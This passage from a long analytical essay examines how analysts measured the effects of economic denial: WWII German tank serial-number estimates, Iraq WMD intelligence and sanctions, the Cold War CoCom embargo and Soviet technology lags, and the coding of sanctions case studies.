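| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

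The conventional estimates were four to nine times too high. Ruggles and Brodie blame this on the myth of German invincibility, which Nazi propagandists had built on the victories in Poland and France. The serial-number estimates were 39 percent too high in the first month, 10 percent too low in the second and 4 percent too low in the third. Popular accounts make the method look more accurate than this. Now I Know's *Tanks for the Info*, for example, gives an estimate of 255 tanks a month against a true figure of 256. Averages like these hide monthly errors that cancel out. The three months in the table average 247 tanks by serial number and 245 in the records.

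Shortly before D-Day, the analysts had to estimate production of the new Panther tank from only two captured examples. Each had 48 wheels with rubber tyres, and each tyre carried the number of the mould used to make it. On one tank, the highest mould number from one manufacturer was 77, in a sample of about 20. The formula gives 77 + 77/20 − 1, or about 80 moulds. British tyre makers knew roughly how much one mould could produce, so the analysts could use the number of moulds to estimate how many wheels, and therefore how many tanks, Germany was making. They estimated that it was building 270 Panthers a month by February 1944, and the records show 276.

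The method failed when the sample was poor. The analysts underestimated the production of assault guns (guns mounted on a tank chassis without a turret) by 71 percent in 1942 and 62 percent in 1943, because field teams had neglected to record the vehicles' markings. A separate estimate from the numbers on the guns themselves gave the right level of production, but the analysts didn't adopt it.

Allied analysts used the serial numbers on V-1 flying bomb components to estimate that Germany had built 18,000 of the bombs in June and July 1944. The true figure was probably no more than 6,000. The analysts' count of components was about right, but the factories lacked the sheet metal to assemble them all.

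### Fighters claimed over Schweinfurt

American bombers attacked Schweinfurt and Regensburg on 17 August 1943, flying most of the way without fighter escort. Air force doctrine held that bombers in close formation could defend themselves, and much of the evidence for judging this came from the bombers' own gunners. That day the gunners claimed to have shot down 288 German fighters, and the escorts claimed another 19. The Germans actually lost between 25 and 35, according to *The Cost of Schweinfurt* (Correll, 2010). After the second Schweinfurt raid, on 14 October, the Americans claimed 186 aircraft, but the Germans had lost 35 to 38, according to WordDisk's *Raid on Schweinfurt*.

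The gunners may have been honest, since several of them could fire at the same fighter and each claim it when it fell, and nobody in a bomber under attack had time to compare claims. But the error changed the apparent result of the battle. The Americans lost 60 bombers on 17 August. By their own count they had destroyed almost five fighters for each bomber lost, but by the German count they had lost about two bombers, each with a crew of ten, for each fighter destroyed.

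*The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history, calls the August claims "certainly too high" but treats them as a sign of how intense the fighting was. That is reasonable, since crews who were attacked more often would make more claims.

Outside observers also sometimes underestimated the damage. After an American raid on two tyre factories in Hanover in July 1943, Allied intelligence estimated that Germany had lost 2,000 aircraft tyres and 6,000 truck tyres. According to the official history, the company's records for the following month show a drop of 3,400 aircraft tyres and 13,000 tyres for motor vehicles. At Herøya in Norway, analysts saw boarded-up walls in photographs and concluded that repairs were fairly advanced, but the Germans had abandoned the unfinished aluminium and magnesium plants there.

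### Iraq's missing weapons

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 km, and kept economic sanctions in place until it complied. UN inspectors soon found a far larger nuclear programme than any intelligence service had suspected. In November 1990, American analysts had judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. *Case Study: Iraq*, from a presidential commission's report on the later intelligence failure, says that embarrassment at having underestimated the programme strongly influenced the analysts' judgements over the following decade.

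Between 1991 and 1998, the inspectors disposed of 480,000 litres of chemical agent and accounted for all but two of Iraq's 819 Scud ballistic missiles, according to Lopez and Cortright (2004), two sanctions scholars writing in *Foreign Affairs*. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before an American and British bombing campaign. They returned in November 2002 and carried out 237 missions to 148 sites in four months.

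American agencies completed a joint assessment, the *Key Judgments* of the National Intelligence Estimate, in October 2002. After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team, searched the country and interrogated captured officials. It published its findings in 2004, beginning with *Regime Strategic Intent*.

| Weapons | US estimate, October 2002 | UN inspectors, by March 2003 | Survey Group, 2004 |
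|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: programme restarted, weapon likely by 2007 to 2009 | No sign of renewed activity | Programme ended in 1991 |
| Chemical | Production renewed, probably 100 to 500 tons in stock | No evidence of a renewed programme | Undeclared stocks destroyed in 1991, no sign of new production |
| Biological | Larger and more advanced than before 1991 | No evidence of a renewed programme | No military programme found after 1996 |
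| Missiles | Some above the range limit, perhaps a few dozen hidden Scuds | One type 30 km above the limit | Designs for longer ranges, no Scuds found |

The commission called the main American assessments "all wrong", apart from the finding that some missiles exceeded the limit. It blamed analysts for becoming so sure that Iraq still had weapons that no evidence could change their minds, but not for suspecting it in the first place, given Iraq's record of deception. When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, most agencies concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets, and they had exactly the same dimensions and material as tubes in rockets it had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed Iraq's explanation as a "cover story".

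Almost all the agencies' information about mobile biological weapons laboratories in Iraq came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also noted that daily reports to the president could seem to confirm one another when they all came from the same source. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme and thought the aluminium tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets.

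The assessment also expressed less doubt as it moved towards publication. According to Gordon and Trainor, much of the evidence on chemical and biological weapons resembled that in a December 2000 estimate, but the caveats were gone and the figure for chemical agent had risen from 100 tons to as much as 500. The classified version began with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), left out "We judge that".

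### Had sanctions disarmed Iraq?

Lopez and Cortright also argued that the absence of weapons in Iraq showed that sanctions had worked, partly through denial. Estimates of the oil revenue that sanctions kept from the Iraqi government run as high as $250 billion, and Iraqi military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. In 1995 American agents in Jordan intercepted 115 missile gyroscopes on their way to Iraq.

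Their argument is also about coercion. Iraq resisted permanent monitoring until November 1993 and then accepted it, hoping to get sanctions lifted. Rolf Ekeus, who led the inspectors, said that sanctions "were what sustained my operation almost for the whole time".

They report that by 1998 Iraq had imported $47 billion less in arms than it would have if it had kept buying at its 1980s pace. But Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, and would probably have bought fewer arms in peacetime even without sanctions.

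The Survey Group's findings make the causes harder to separate. The Gulf War had crippled the chemical weapons programme, and air strikes had hit much of the missile industry. Iraq then secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, so the next decade of import restrictions cannot explain their absence, though sanctions may explain why Iraq did not replace them. The Survey Group attributes this restraint to Saddam Hussein's wish to end or outlast sanctions, or to his fear of attack if anyone discovered new weapons.

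Denial was incomplete. Iraq raised more than $11 billion outside UN control and imported at least 380 missile engines. By 2003 it could probably have made large quantities of mustard gas within three to six months. But its ability to restart a nuclear programme had steadily decayed, and spare parts and foreign technical help had become hard to get.

Missile development accelerated in the four years without inspectors, but the Survey Group found no restart of the other programmes. This rough test suggests that inspectors on the ground were not essential to Iraq's restraint in those years, though it does not show whether sanctions or the threat of force mattered more. No one can say how long the restraint would have lasted. The Survey Group thought that Iraq was close to a de facto end to sanctions by the end of 1999. Lopez and Cortright reply that the Security Council agreed on a narrower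 and more sustainable embargo in May 2002. The war began ten months later.

The harm to civilians is a separate objection. Lopez and Cortright accept that sanctions, together with war damage, helped cause hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths among children. Five years earlier, Cortright and Lopez (1999), in *Suspend Sanctions Against Iraq*, had said that the costs "far outweigh the current gains". The number of deaths is disputed. Rubin, in *Sanctions on Iraq*, traces the often-quoted figure of a million to the Iraqi government, which had an obvious interest in a high number. Household surveys after 2003 did not find the large rise in child mortality that earlier surveys had reported. Schelling's definition of successful economic warfare would exclude these deaths, since it covers only costs to the country imposing the controls.

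### Why Iraq hid its weakness

Saddam wanted the UN to believe that Iraq had disarmed, but he also wanted to look strong enough to deter enemies at home and abroad. Senior Iraqi officials considered Iran the main enemy. A full and convincing admission that Iraq had disarmed would have helped persuade the UN but made Iraq look weak to those enemies.

Iraq had also made the truth hard to prove. In 1991 its leaders decided not to declare the biological weapons programme and ordered officials to erase all evidence of it. When Iraq later said that the weapons were gone, it could not document their destruction, and inspectors had already caught it lying. Only a few of Saddam's advisers knew about some of the decisions to disarm, so even a well-placed spy might have reported in good faith that the weapons existed.

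Bluffing of this kind can make successful denial look like failure. Lopez and Cortright say that sceptics in Washington took intercepted shipments as evidence that sanctions were failing, because the shipments showed that Iraq was still trying. But shipments can be intercepted under a tight embargo or a leaky one, and an analyst can't tell which it is without knowing how much got through.

The Survey Group concluded that Saddam meant to revive his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, but it found no written plan. Much of the evidence came from detainees who feared prosecution and tended to blame people who were dead or out of reach. The finding that Iraq had no stockpiles is firmer than any claim about what it would have done without sanctions, because the group could search buildings for weapons.

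### What made some estimates better

The German army could not easily falsify its serial numbers without confusing its own supply of spare parts. It tried to hide who made its tanks by replacing company names with three-letter codes after 1940. But Krupp's works in Magdeburg filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code on them, and army inspectors kept using the same personal stamps. It is usually harder to change what a factory produces, or how it tracks production, than to make false statements about either.

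Physical evidence helps only if analysts are willing to accept what it implies. The aluminium tubes were also physical evidence, and their dimensions pointed to the right answer. The tank analysts could compare several sets of numbers, on chassis, engines and gearboxes, so a mistake about one would show up as a disagreement with the others. A hundred reports from Curveball could not be checked against each other in this way, because they all came from one source.

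A stated range is useful only if the evidence supports it. Ruggles and Brodie used the size of their sample to calculate odds of 13 in 14 that their estimate of 80 tyre moulds was less than 10 percent too low. The 2002 estimate also gave a range for Iraq's chemical stockpile, starting at 100 tons, even though the agencies admitted that they had little specific information. The Survey Group found only a small number of old, abandoned munitions.

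Checking could have begun before the war. By March 2003 UN inspectors had visited suspect sites, rejected the centrifuge explanation for the tubes and found that documents about a supposed uranium purchase in Niger were not authentic. People within the American agencies had serious doubts about Curveball before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the Security Council, but nobody told him.

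## The Cold War embargo: measured lags and Soviet records

Western analysts could not inspect Soviet factories as they had inspected German ones. To judge the embargo on the Soviet bloc, they mostly compared Soviet products with Western ones and estimated the gap in years. In 1981, a KGB officer gave documents to French intelligence in which Soviet officials had recorded what they obtained from the West and how much it had saved them.

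### How CoCom worked

In CoCom, officials from the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan met regularly in Paris to agree on a list of technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. CoCom had no treaty, and each government enforced the list in its own way. Every member had to agree to add or remove an item. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc for civilian use had to ask for an exception, which any other member could veto. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) report in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that exceptions numbered in the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the members agreed to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

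*An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, a chapter of a 1987 National Academies report, describes trade with countries outside CoCom as the embargo's weakest point. A dealer in a neutral country could buy a computer legally and send it east, and few CoCom members checked where goods went after the first sale. Only the United States required foreign buyers to get its permission before reselling. The report's panel of former officials, executives and academics nevertheless thought that CoCom had become much more reliable since the start of the decade.

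### Dating equivalent products

A lag is how much later one side reaches a given technical level than the other. To measure it, an analyst picks a Soviet product, finds the closest American equivalent and compares their dates. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) used the dates when customers first received equivalent civilian machines. Soviet copying made the matching easier. The Ryad mainframes followed IBM's designs closely, and the SM-4 minicomputer could run unmodified software written for the American machine it copied.

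| Technology | US lead in years |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor working memory | 3 to 5 |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 |

Comparing dates of first delivery understates the lag of a country that can build a good machine but not many of them. Firms outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The American company DEC had installed almost 100,000 of its PDP-11 minicomputers by the end of 1981, after about a decade of production. Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 SM machines a year by 1982. After allowing for quantity, quality and performance for the price, the analysts added about four years to the mainframe lag, bringing it to 11 or 12 years.

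The right figure to use depends on who needs the computers. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough of them for military and civilian projects that needed only a few, but that all other users would face shortages. First delivery is therefore the better guide to what a missile designer could get, while volume production better reflects the supply to industry. A prototype would give an earlier date than either. The Soviet Union probably had a 64-kilobit memory chip in sample production by the early 1980s, but samples were too few to supply factories or the army.

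The method also leaves out the worst cases, because an analyst can calculate a complete lag only for a product that the Soviet Union eventually matched. The first American commercial supercomputer reached its buyer in 1976, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet one before 1985, so the lag was still growing and would reach at least nine years by the CIA's estimate. Leaving out unmatched products makes the average lag too low, a bias known as a selection effect.

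### How far behind were the Soviet armed forces?

In a broader 1983 estimate, American intelligence agencies judged that the technology available for future Soviet weapons was generally about five years behind the West's. They put the gap at as much as 15 years in some important areas of computing, but judged that the Soviet Union led in chemical warfare and parts of laser research. The National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984) reproduces the estimate's summary.

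The agencies also found that the Soviet Union took, on average, six years less than the United States to put computer technology into deployed weapons. Suppose American engineers have a new computer in 1970 and Soviet engineers match it in 1976. If the American forces need twelve years to put it into a weapon and the Soviet forces need six, both will have it in the field in 1982, and the Soviet lag will have disappeared. The agencies thought this faster deployment made up for only part of the Soviet lag in computing, and they warned that they did not fully understand where either side stood.

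Other estimates fell in a similar range. A 1986 CIA report cited by Merton put the Soviet semiconductor industry eight to nine years behind. That is well above the 1985 figures for memory chips and microprocessors, but close to them once several years are added for quality and volume. The 1987 panel concluded in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that the Soviet Union was five to ten years behind in most technologies with both civilian and military uses and not closing the gap.

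There was less agreement about the trend. In March 1985 the CIA's computer analysts expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind for the rest of the decade. Six months later the Pentagon reported in a published paper that Soviet efforts had narrowed the Western lead in nearly all key technologies, particularly microelectronics. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the Defense Department calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The CIA may have written the Pentagon's paper as well. In the *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), which accompanied a copy of the paper, the head of CIA analysis told an acquaintance that the unnamed authors' graphics and style might look familiar.

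### Why a lag is not an effect

None of these figures measures the embargo's effect, because they don't account for how far the Soviet Union would have lagged without it. If Soviet mainframes trailed by eight years and would have trailed by six without the embargo, the embargo added only two. Part of the lag also came from how quickly the leading countries advanced. The CIA thought that the Soviet Union had made real progress in computing, but that the United States and Japan had progressed much faster.

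Lind and Mastanduno report that Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. Mountain was judging a programme he ran, and "contributed" could mean that the controls accounted for the whole lead or only a small part of it.

The CIA's analysts were more sceptical. In their 1985 study, they gave nine reasons for the Soviet lag in computing, including central planning, secrecy, production quotas, poor customer support and officials' fear that computers would loosen the state's grip on information. Export controls were not among the nine, and the 1986 semiconductor report described them as only "possibly" a factor. But in the 1985 study the analysts also predicted that the Soviet Union could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time, if it bought complete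 factories or detailed production know-how, as it had before. If so, refusing to sell them must have preserved part of those gaps.

Goods that the West did sell offer some evidence of what would have happened without the embargo. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers. According to a 1975 survey cited by Merton, many of them stood unused years later, and 85 percent of Soviet design offices still copied drawings by hand with tracing paper. Political caution may explain some of this, since photocopiers could spread uncensored material. Still, it is hard to blame the embargo when the Soviets left machines they already had unused.

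### The Farewell papers

The KGB officer who approached the French was code-named Farewell. His documents included reports by the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated the development of all Soviet weapons. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) made much of their content public.

Design bureaus in 12 defense industries sent the Commission requests for specific Western documents and equipment. The ministry that built mainframes asked for the documentation of three IBM models. Another request, for parts of a cruise missile's memory, had a budget of 170,000 rubles. The Commission approved the requests and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence and other collectors. The ministries later reported what they had received and what it was worth.

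The reports showed that collectors fully met more than 3,500 requests during the five-year plan of 1976 to 1980, half the total according to the National Academies' panel. According to the Pentagon's paper, collectors met only about a third of requests each year, wholly or in part. Both figures can be true because unmet requests stayed on the list. The ministries judged 5 to 10 percent of the 3,500 to be the most significant for military research.

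About 70 percent of the most significant items were under some form of Western control, including secrecy classification as well as export controls. A failure rate for the controls would be the share of the controlled technology the Soviet Union wanted that it managed to get. The 70 percent figure is instead the share of stolen items that were controlled, which was bound to be high because Soviet spies had no need to steal what Soviet trade officials could buy. The figure stayed about the same in the early 1980s, after the West had tightened controls, but this doesn't show whether the tightening worked. If the numbers of controlled and uncontrolled items stolen had both halved, the percentage would not have changed.

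The Pentagon took the unmet requests as a strong sign that Western controls and counterintelligence had some effect. That is plausible, but requests were growing by about 15 percent a year, and a long list of unmet requests may partly reflect how much the designers asked for. Intelligence sources also told the panel that the Soviet Union paid at least twice the market price for technology it obtained illegally, which is another sign that the controls had some effect.

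### What the savings figures mean

Two ministries, one for aviation and one for armour and electro-optics, reported saving almost half a billion rubles in research costs over the five years, which the Pentagon converted to $800 million. One purpose of the embargo, the National Academies explain, was to deny the Soviet Union such savings by making it pay for its own research instead of learning from the West's successes and dead ends.

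The officials who valued these acquisitions had a reason to exaggerate, unlike the factories that numbered German tanks. They worked for the ministries that had asked for the items, and their reports went up to the Central Committee of the Communist Party. The Pentagon accepted that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but considered these figures conservative because they left out capital costs. That omission suggests the figures are incomplete, but it doesn't show that the savings they do include are accurate. The counts of requests and items are probably more reliable, since a minister could more easily exaggerate what a document had saved than claim to have a machine that had never arrived.

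All the ministries together recorded savings of about 1.4 billion rubles, but that figure covers only part of the acquisitions. The Commission was meanwhile reserving about half a billion rubles a year for purchases, or 2.5 billion over a five-year plan. The accounts do not prove that the programme was worth the money, though it may have been, since the Commission may not have spent the full reserve and the savings do not count any improvement in the weapons.

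The best acquisition was probably the documentation for the American F-18 fighter. Soviet officials credited it with saving five years of development and the equivalent of $55 million on a new radar. Yet the basic time needed to field an advanced Soviet weapon stayed about the same, according to the Pentagon's paper. Designers apparently used the gains to build more sophisticated weapons rather than to finish sooner. The panel pointed out that the Soviet Union got this kind of radar technology through espionage, which export controls do little to stop.

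### Why acquisition is not absorption

Absorption is a target's ability to make productive use of the technology it acquires. According to the Pentagon, the Soviet military industries used about half of the 30,000 pieces of equipment and a fifth of the 400,000 documents they collected in the late 1970s.

Even a complete imported factory could fall far short of its capacity. The Soviet Union bought one from a Japanese firm to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that withstands radiation. The Japanese handed it over in December 1976, the year they stopped making such memory themselves. The plant could in theory produce 120 million bits a year, but according to the CIA it produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The equipment worked, but the Soviet metals fed into it were not good enough.

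The National Academies' panel thought copying usually failed for reasons like these. Taking a chip apart reveals its design but not how to manufacture it reliably, and even American firms with full access to the process needed great care and a lot of time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries. The panel concluded that losing a few units of most products would have little military effect. It made an exception for what it called keystone equipment, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, because a few of these machines can make large quantities of other products.

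Poor coordination wasted some of the technology that got through the embargo. In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry describe Soviet archival records of a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, often bidding against one another.

### The Pentagon's estimate of what controls saved

In 1985 the Defense Department also published a study of how much money controls had saved the West, which the panel examined in the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*. The study's military and technical experts reviewed some 2,000 licence applications, mostly for direct exports to the Soviet bloc that the government had rejected in 1983 and 1984. They picked out 79 for advanced, militarily important technology that Soviet engineers could probably copy. They estimated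 that approving these would have saved the Soviet Union between $500 million and $1 billion a year for 13 years, and that the United States and its allies would have had to spend about as much again to counter the improved Soviet weapons.

The panel found this unconvincing. The experts had not checked whether the Soviet Union already had the same technology, could get it elsewhere, or had an industry able to use it. They explained only some of their criteria, and the Pentagon did not supply the data behind the estimates when the panel asked.

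Written as a formula, the benefit of refusing a sale is

B = V × a × (1 − s)

where V is what the technology would be worth to the target if it made full use of it, a is the share of that value it can absorb, and s is the share it can get by other means. The Pentagon's study in effect set a at 1 and s at 0. If Soviet industry could absorb only half the value and could get half of it elsewhere, the benefit falls to a quarter, or $125 million to $250 million a year.

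The Farewell papers provide a rough check on the estimate. At the Pentagon's own exchange rate, the 1.4 billion rubles of savings they record come to about $450 million a year. The estimate therefore implies that granting the 79 refused licences would have saved the Soviet Union more than it recorded from a large part of its worldwide collection effort. That looks high, even though the two figures do not cover quite the same costs and some of the refused items may have been unusually valuable.

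The experts considered only 79 of about 2,000 applications worth counting, which suggested to the panel that most of the benefit of controls came from a narrow range of products.

### What controls cost the United States

The panel commissioned a consultant to estimate what the export controls cost, and the total for 1985 was $9.3 billion. Of this, $5.9 billion was lost sales to other Western countries, and only $1.4 billion was lost sales to the East. The rest came from paperwork, reduced research spending, refused licences and lost profits of foreign affiliates. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, the consultant estimated that 188,000 jobs were lost and that the wider cost to the economy was $17.1 billion.

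The $9.3 billion and the Pentagon's $1 billion measure different things, so they don't show that controls cost nine times what they were worth. The consultant compared the American system with a world in which every CoCom country ran the same system, not with a world without controls. The $9.3 billion is therefore mostly the cost of the United States being stricter and slower than its allies. The Pentagon's figure is the benefit of refusing a few dozen direct sales to the bloc. The panel printed the $9.3 billion to indicate the scale of the costs but did not base its recommendations on it.

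Richard Perle, the assistant secretary of defense who had pushed for tighter controls, dismissed the panel as "largely interested parties", since its members included executives of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. But its chair was a former Air Force chief of staff, its members also included a former defense secretary and a former head of the National Security Agency, and it supported export controls in principle. Perle's objection applies more strongly to the panel's survey, in which 52 percent of firms reported losing sales because of controls. These firms wanted looser rules and had few records to back up their answers.

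The best evidence on costs comes from a change in the licensing rules. In April 1984 the government stopped requiring licences for about half the categories of scientific instruments it controlled, and eight months later it reimposed many of the requirements. An analysis for the panel, adjusted for exchange rates, prices and foreign demand, found that exports rose about 7 percent above what they would otherwise have been, then fell 12 percent below. Because the rule changed twice in opposite directions, a general trend is unlikely to explain the result. Nobody could run a comparable test of the embargo's effect on the Soviet Union, because the embargo was already in force before the first Soviet computer was built.

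### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved keystone equipment. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines for about $17 million. The Norwegian paperwork described the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and in Japan they passed as older models not on CoCom's list. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Lind and Mastanduno say the Americans discovered these propellers in 1987. Merton says the sale was exposed in 1982, but Galeev and Sastry say the suppliers were still adjusting the software on site until 1984.

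Some in Congress put the damage at $30 billion, more than 1,700 times the price of the machines. Merton traces this figure mainly to a claim that the United States would have to replace its entire fleet of nuclear submarines, and considers it hyperbole. A fair estimate would have to start with how noisy Soviet submarines would have been without the sale. Toshiba had previously turned the Soviet buyers down, but agreed to sell after learning that French firms were selling them similar machines. The Pentagon's 1985 paper mentions other Western equipment, including an acoustic spectrum analyser, that Soviet engineers were using to quiet submarines. The milling machines may have brought quieter propellers forward by several years, or by rather less.

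The case nonetheless shows that the Soviet Union could absorb some Western technology, at least with the suppliers' help and in a high-priority military programme that needed only a few machines.

### Did imported machinery make Soviet industry more productive?

Economists tried to measure absorption across whole industries. They used production functions, equations that relate an industry's output to the labour and capital it employs. If Western machinery is one input and all other machinery another, a simple version is

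Y = A × D^α × W^β × L^γ

where Y is output, D is domestic and other non-Western capital, W is Western capital, L is labour and A is the general level of efficiency. The exponents show by what percentage output rises when an input rises by 1 percent. What an extra ruble of Western machinery adds to output is then βY/W, and for other machinery it is αY/D.

In the mid-1970s Donald Green and Herbert Levine estimated that Western machinery was clearly more productive than other machinery in the Soviet economy. If so, the Soviets absorbed it well and denying it would hurt them. Weitzman (1979), in *Technology Transfer to the USSR*, found no significant difference in productivity between Western and other capital from 1960 to 1975, either in Soviet industry as a whole or in chemicals, petroleum and machinery separately.

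The conflict is not very surprising, because Western machines were a small part of total capital. If they made up 5 percent of it and α is 0.38, a β of 0.02 means that a ruble of Western machinery is exactly as productive as a ruble of other capital, and a β of 0.04 means that it is twice as productive. A few years of Soviet statistics can hardly distinguish 0.02 from 0.04, so Weitzman could have missed a real difference.

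A German machine can be much better than a Soviet one and still add no more output per ruble if the ruble value that an economist assigns to it already reflects its higher quality. Soviet planners may have sent Western machines to their best factories, which would make the machines look more productive than they were. Both studies cover machinery that the West agreed to sell, and the items it refused may have been more valuable. Neither study measured military output.

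### Did the embargo matter?

Philip Hanson, a leading authority on Soviet acquisition of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped delay them. Lind and Mastanduno, who quote him, put more weight on the Soviet economy. In their view, the Soviet Union stole or smuggled much of the technology it needed but failed to spread it through its industries, because managers who had to meet monthly quotas had no reason to risk a new process.

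These positions are compatible, because Soviet inefficiency could explain most of an eight-year lag even if the embargo added a year or two. A government cannot infer from a ranking of the causes what would happen if it removed one of them. The two causes also interact. An economy that absorbs technology badly loses less when it cannot buy a given machine, but if it also innovates badly, it has more need to buy.

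Lind and Mastanduno probably go too far in saying that access was not the problem. The 1987 panel thought an absolute embargo was possible only for very expensive items that exist in small numbers, giving supercomputers as its example. Supercomputers were among the technologies in which the Soviet Union trailed most. The CIA was reasonably confident that the shortage of fast computers had delayed, weakened or prevented some military systems, with missile defence among the most likely to be affected. For other systems, it could not tell whether Soviet designers had wanted better computers or had planned around the ones they had. Hanson's "probably" seems about right, at least for this part of the embargo, but nobody has produced a credible estimate of the delay in years.

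### Testing the comparison with China

Lind and Mastanduno are pessimistic about the present controls. They argue that China also obtains restricted technology but, unlike the Soviet Union, can absorb it. They cite China's 80 percent share of the world supply of lithium-ion batteries and of solar cell exports, and Huawei's recovery from American sanctions.

However, better absorption makes denial more valuable when the target really does go without the item. Suppose, in the formula above, that the Soviet Union could absorb 30 percent of a technology's value and get 30 percent of it by other means. Refusing to sell then deprives it of 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percent of the value. If China can absorb 90 percent and get 60 percent by other means, refusing to sell deprives it of 0.9 × 0.4, or 36 percent, even though it can get twice as large a share by other means. These numbers are invented, but they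 show that the argument depends on how much China can replace, not on how well it uses what it gets. If it could replace 90 percent, the loss would fall to 9 percent and Lind and Mastanduno would be right.

Their examples do not show how much that is. Chinese firms came to dominate batteries and solar panels while under no embargo, and the solar firms had foreign expertise and capital. China also absorbs technology imperfectly. Its companies and local governments have stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, which Galeev and Sastry compare to the Soviet scramble for computers.

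China's ability to absorb foreign technology may also have less to do with markets than the comparison assumes. In the 1950s, while China was setting up a planned economy, the Soviet Union helped it build 156 large industrial projects and supplied both machinery and training. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2023) followed the plants for over four decades and found that the know-how permanently raised the quantity and quality of their output. Part of the Soviet Union's own trouble with foreign technology may therefore have been that stolen machines seldom came with anyone to explain them, which would be some evidence that the embargo worked.

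The quantities also differ. The Soviet armed forces could meet many of their needs with a few good computers, which smugglers could supply. Training a frontier AI model takes many thousands of chips, so for China the lag in volume production matters more than the date of a first prototype or the lag between AI models on a single benchmark. However, a Chinese company can rent those chips from a data centre abroad, which no Soviet design bureau could do.

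## Sanctions research: coding hundreds of cases

CoCom was a single embargo, and one case cannot show how much of the Soviet lag it caused. Political scientists and economists have tried to avoid this problem by collecting many episodes of economic pressure, scoring each one and looking for patterns. In most episodes, one government (the sender) tries to coerce another (the target) by cutting trade or finance, or by threatening to. Scholars have drawn two well-known success rates, 34 percent and 5 percent, from the same list of cases.

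### How an episode becomes a number

Two former US Treasury officials, Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott, began the best-known collection of sanctions cases in 1982. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) contains 174 case studies from the First World War to 2000. These yield 204 observations because some cases involve several targets, goals or phases. The team relied heavily on earlier scholars' conclusions and gave each episode two scores.

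| Score | Policy result | Contribution of sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | Negative |
| 2 | Unclear but possibly positive | Little or none |
| 3 | Goals partly realised | Substantial |
| 4 | Goals largely or entirely realised | Decisive |

They multiply the two scores and count a product of 9 or more as a success. A 2 on either scale gives at most 4 × 2 = 8, so a success needs at least a 3 on both. If the sender gets everything it wanted but the sanctions had little to do with it, the case counts as a failure.

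The multiplication therefore amounts to asking two yes-or-no questions, whether the sender got at least part of what it wanted and whether sanctions contributed substantially. The success rate is 54 percent if only the first answer must be yes, and 34 percent if both must be. The difference depends entirely on judgements about what would have happened without the sanctions.

The success rate has hardly changed between editions. The first, in 1985, covered 103 cases and reported success in 36 percent, according to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*. The rate was 34 percent in both the second edition, in 1990 (41 of 120 observations), and the third (70 of 204). But it varies a good deal with the sender's goal.

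| Sender's goal | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Weakening military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |

Although the average stayed steady, sanctions that the United States imposed with little or no help from other countries became much less successful. They succeeded in 10 of 16 cases between 1945 and 1969, but in only 10 of 52 between 1970 and 2000. Hufbauer and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the country's shrinking weight in the world economy. After the Second World War, it had been the main supplier of many critical goods, and sometimes the only one.

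In an essay for Cato Unbound, the team said that outcomes lie on a continuum and that it had drawn the line between success and failure for "bean-counting purposes," though readers have mostly remembered the resulting count.

### Pape's recount

In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 cases that the second edition had counted as successful (it counted one twice, for a total of 41 successes) and accepted only five. To accept a case, he required that the target had conceded a significant part of the demands, that the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions before the target changed course, and that there was no more credible explanation for the change.

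| Pape's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Force decided the outcome | 18 |
| The target made no meaningful concession | 8 |
| The case was a commercial dispute | 6 |
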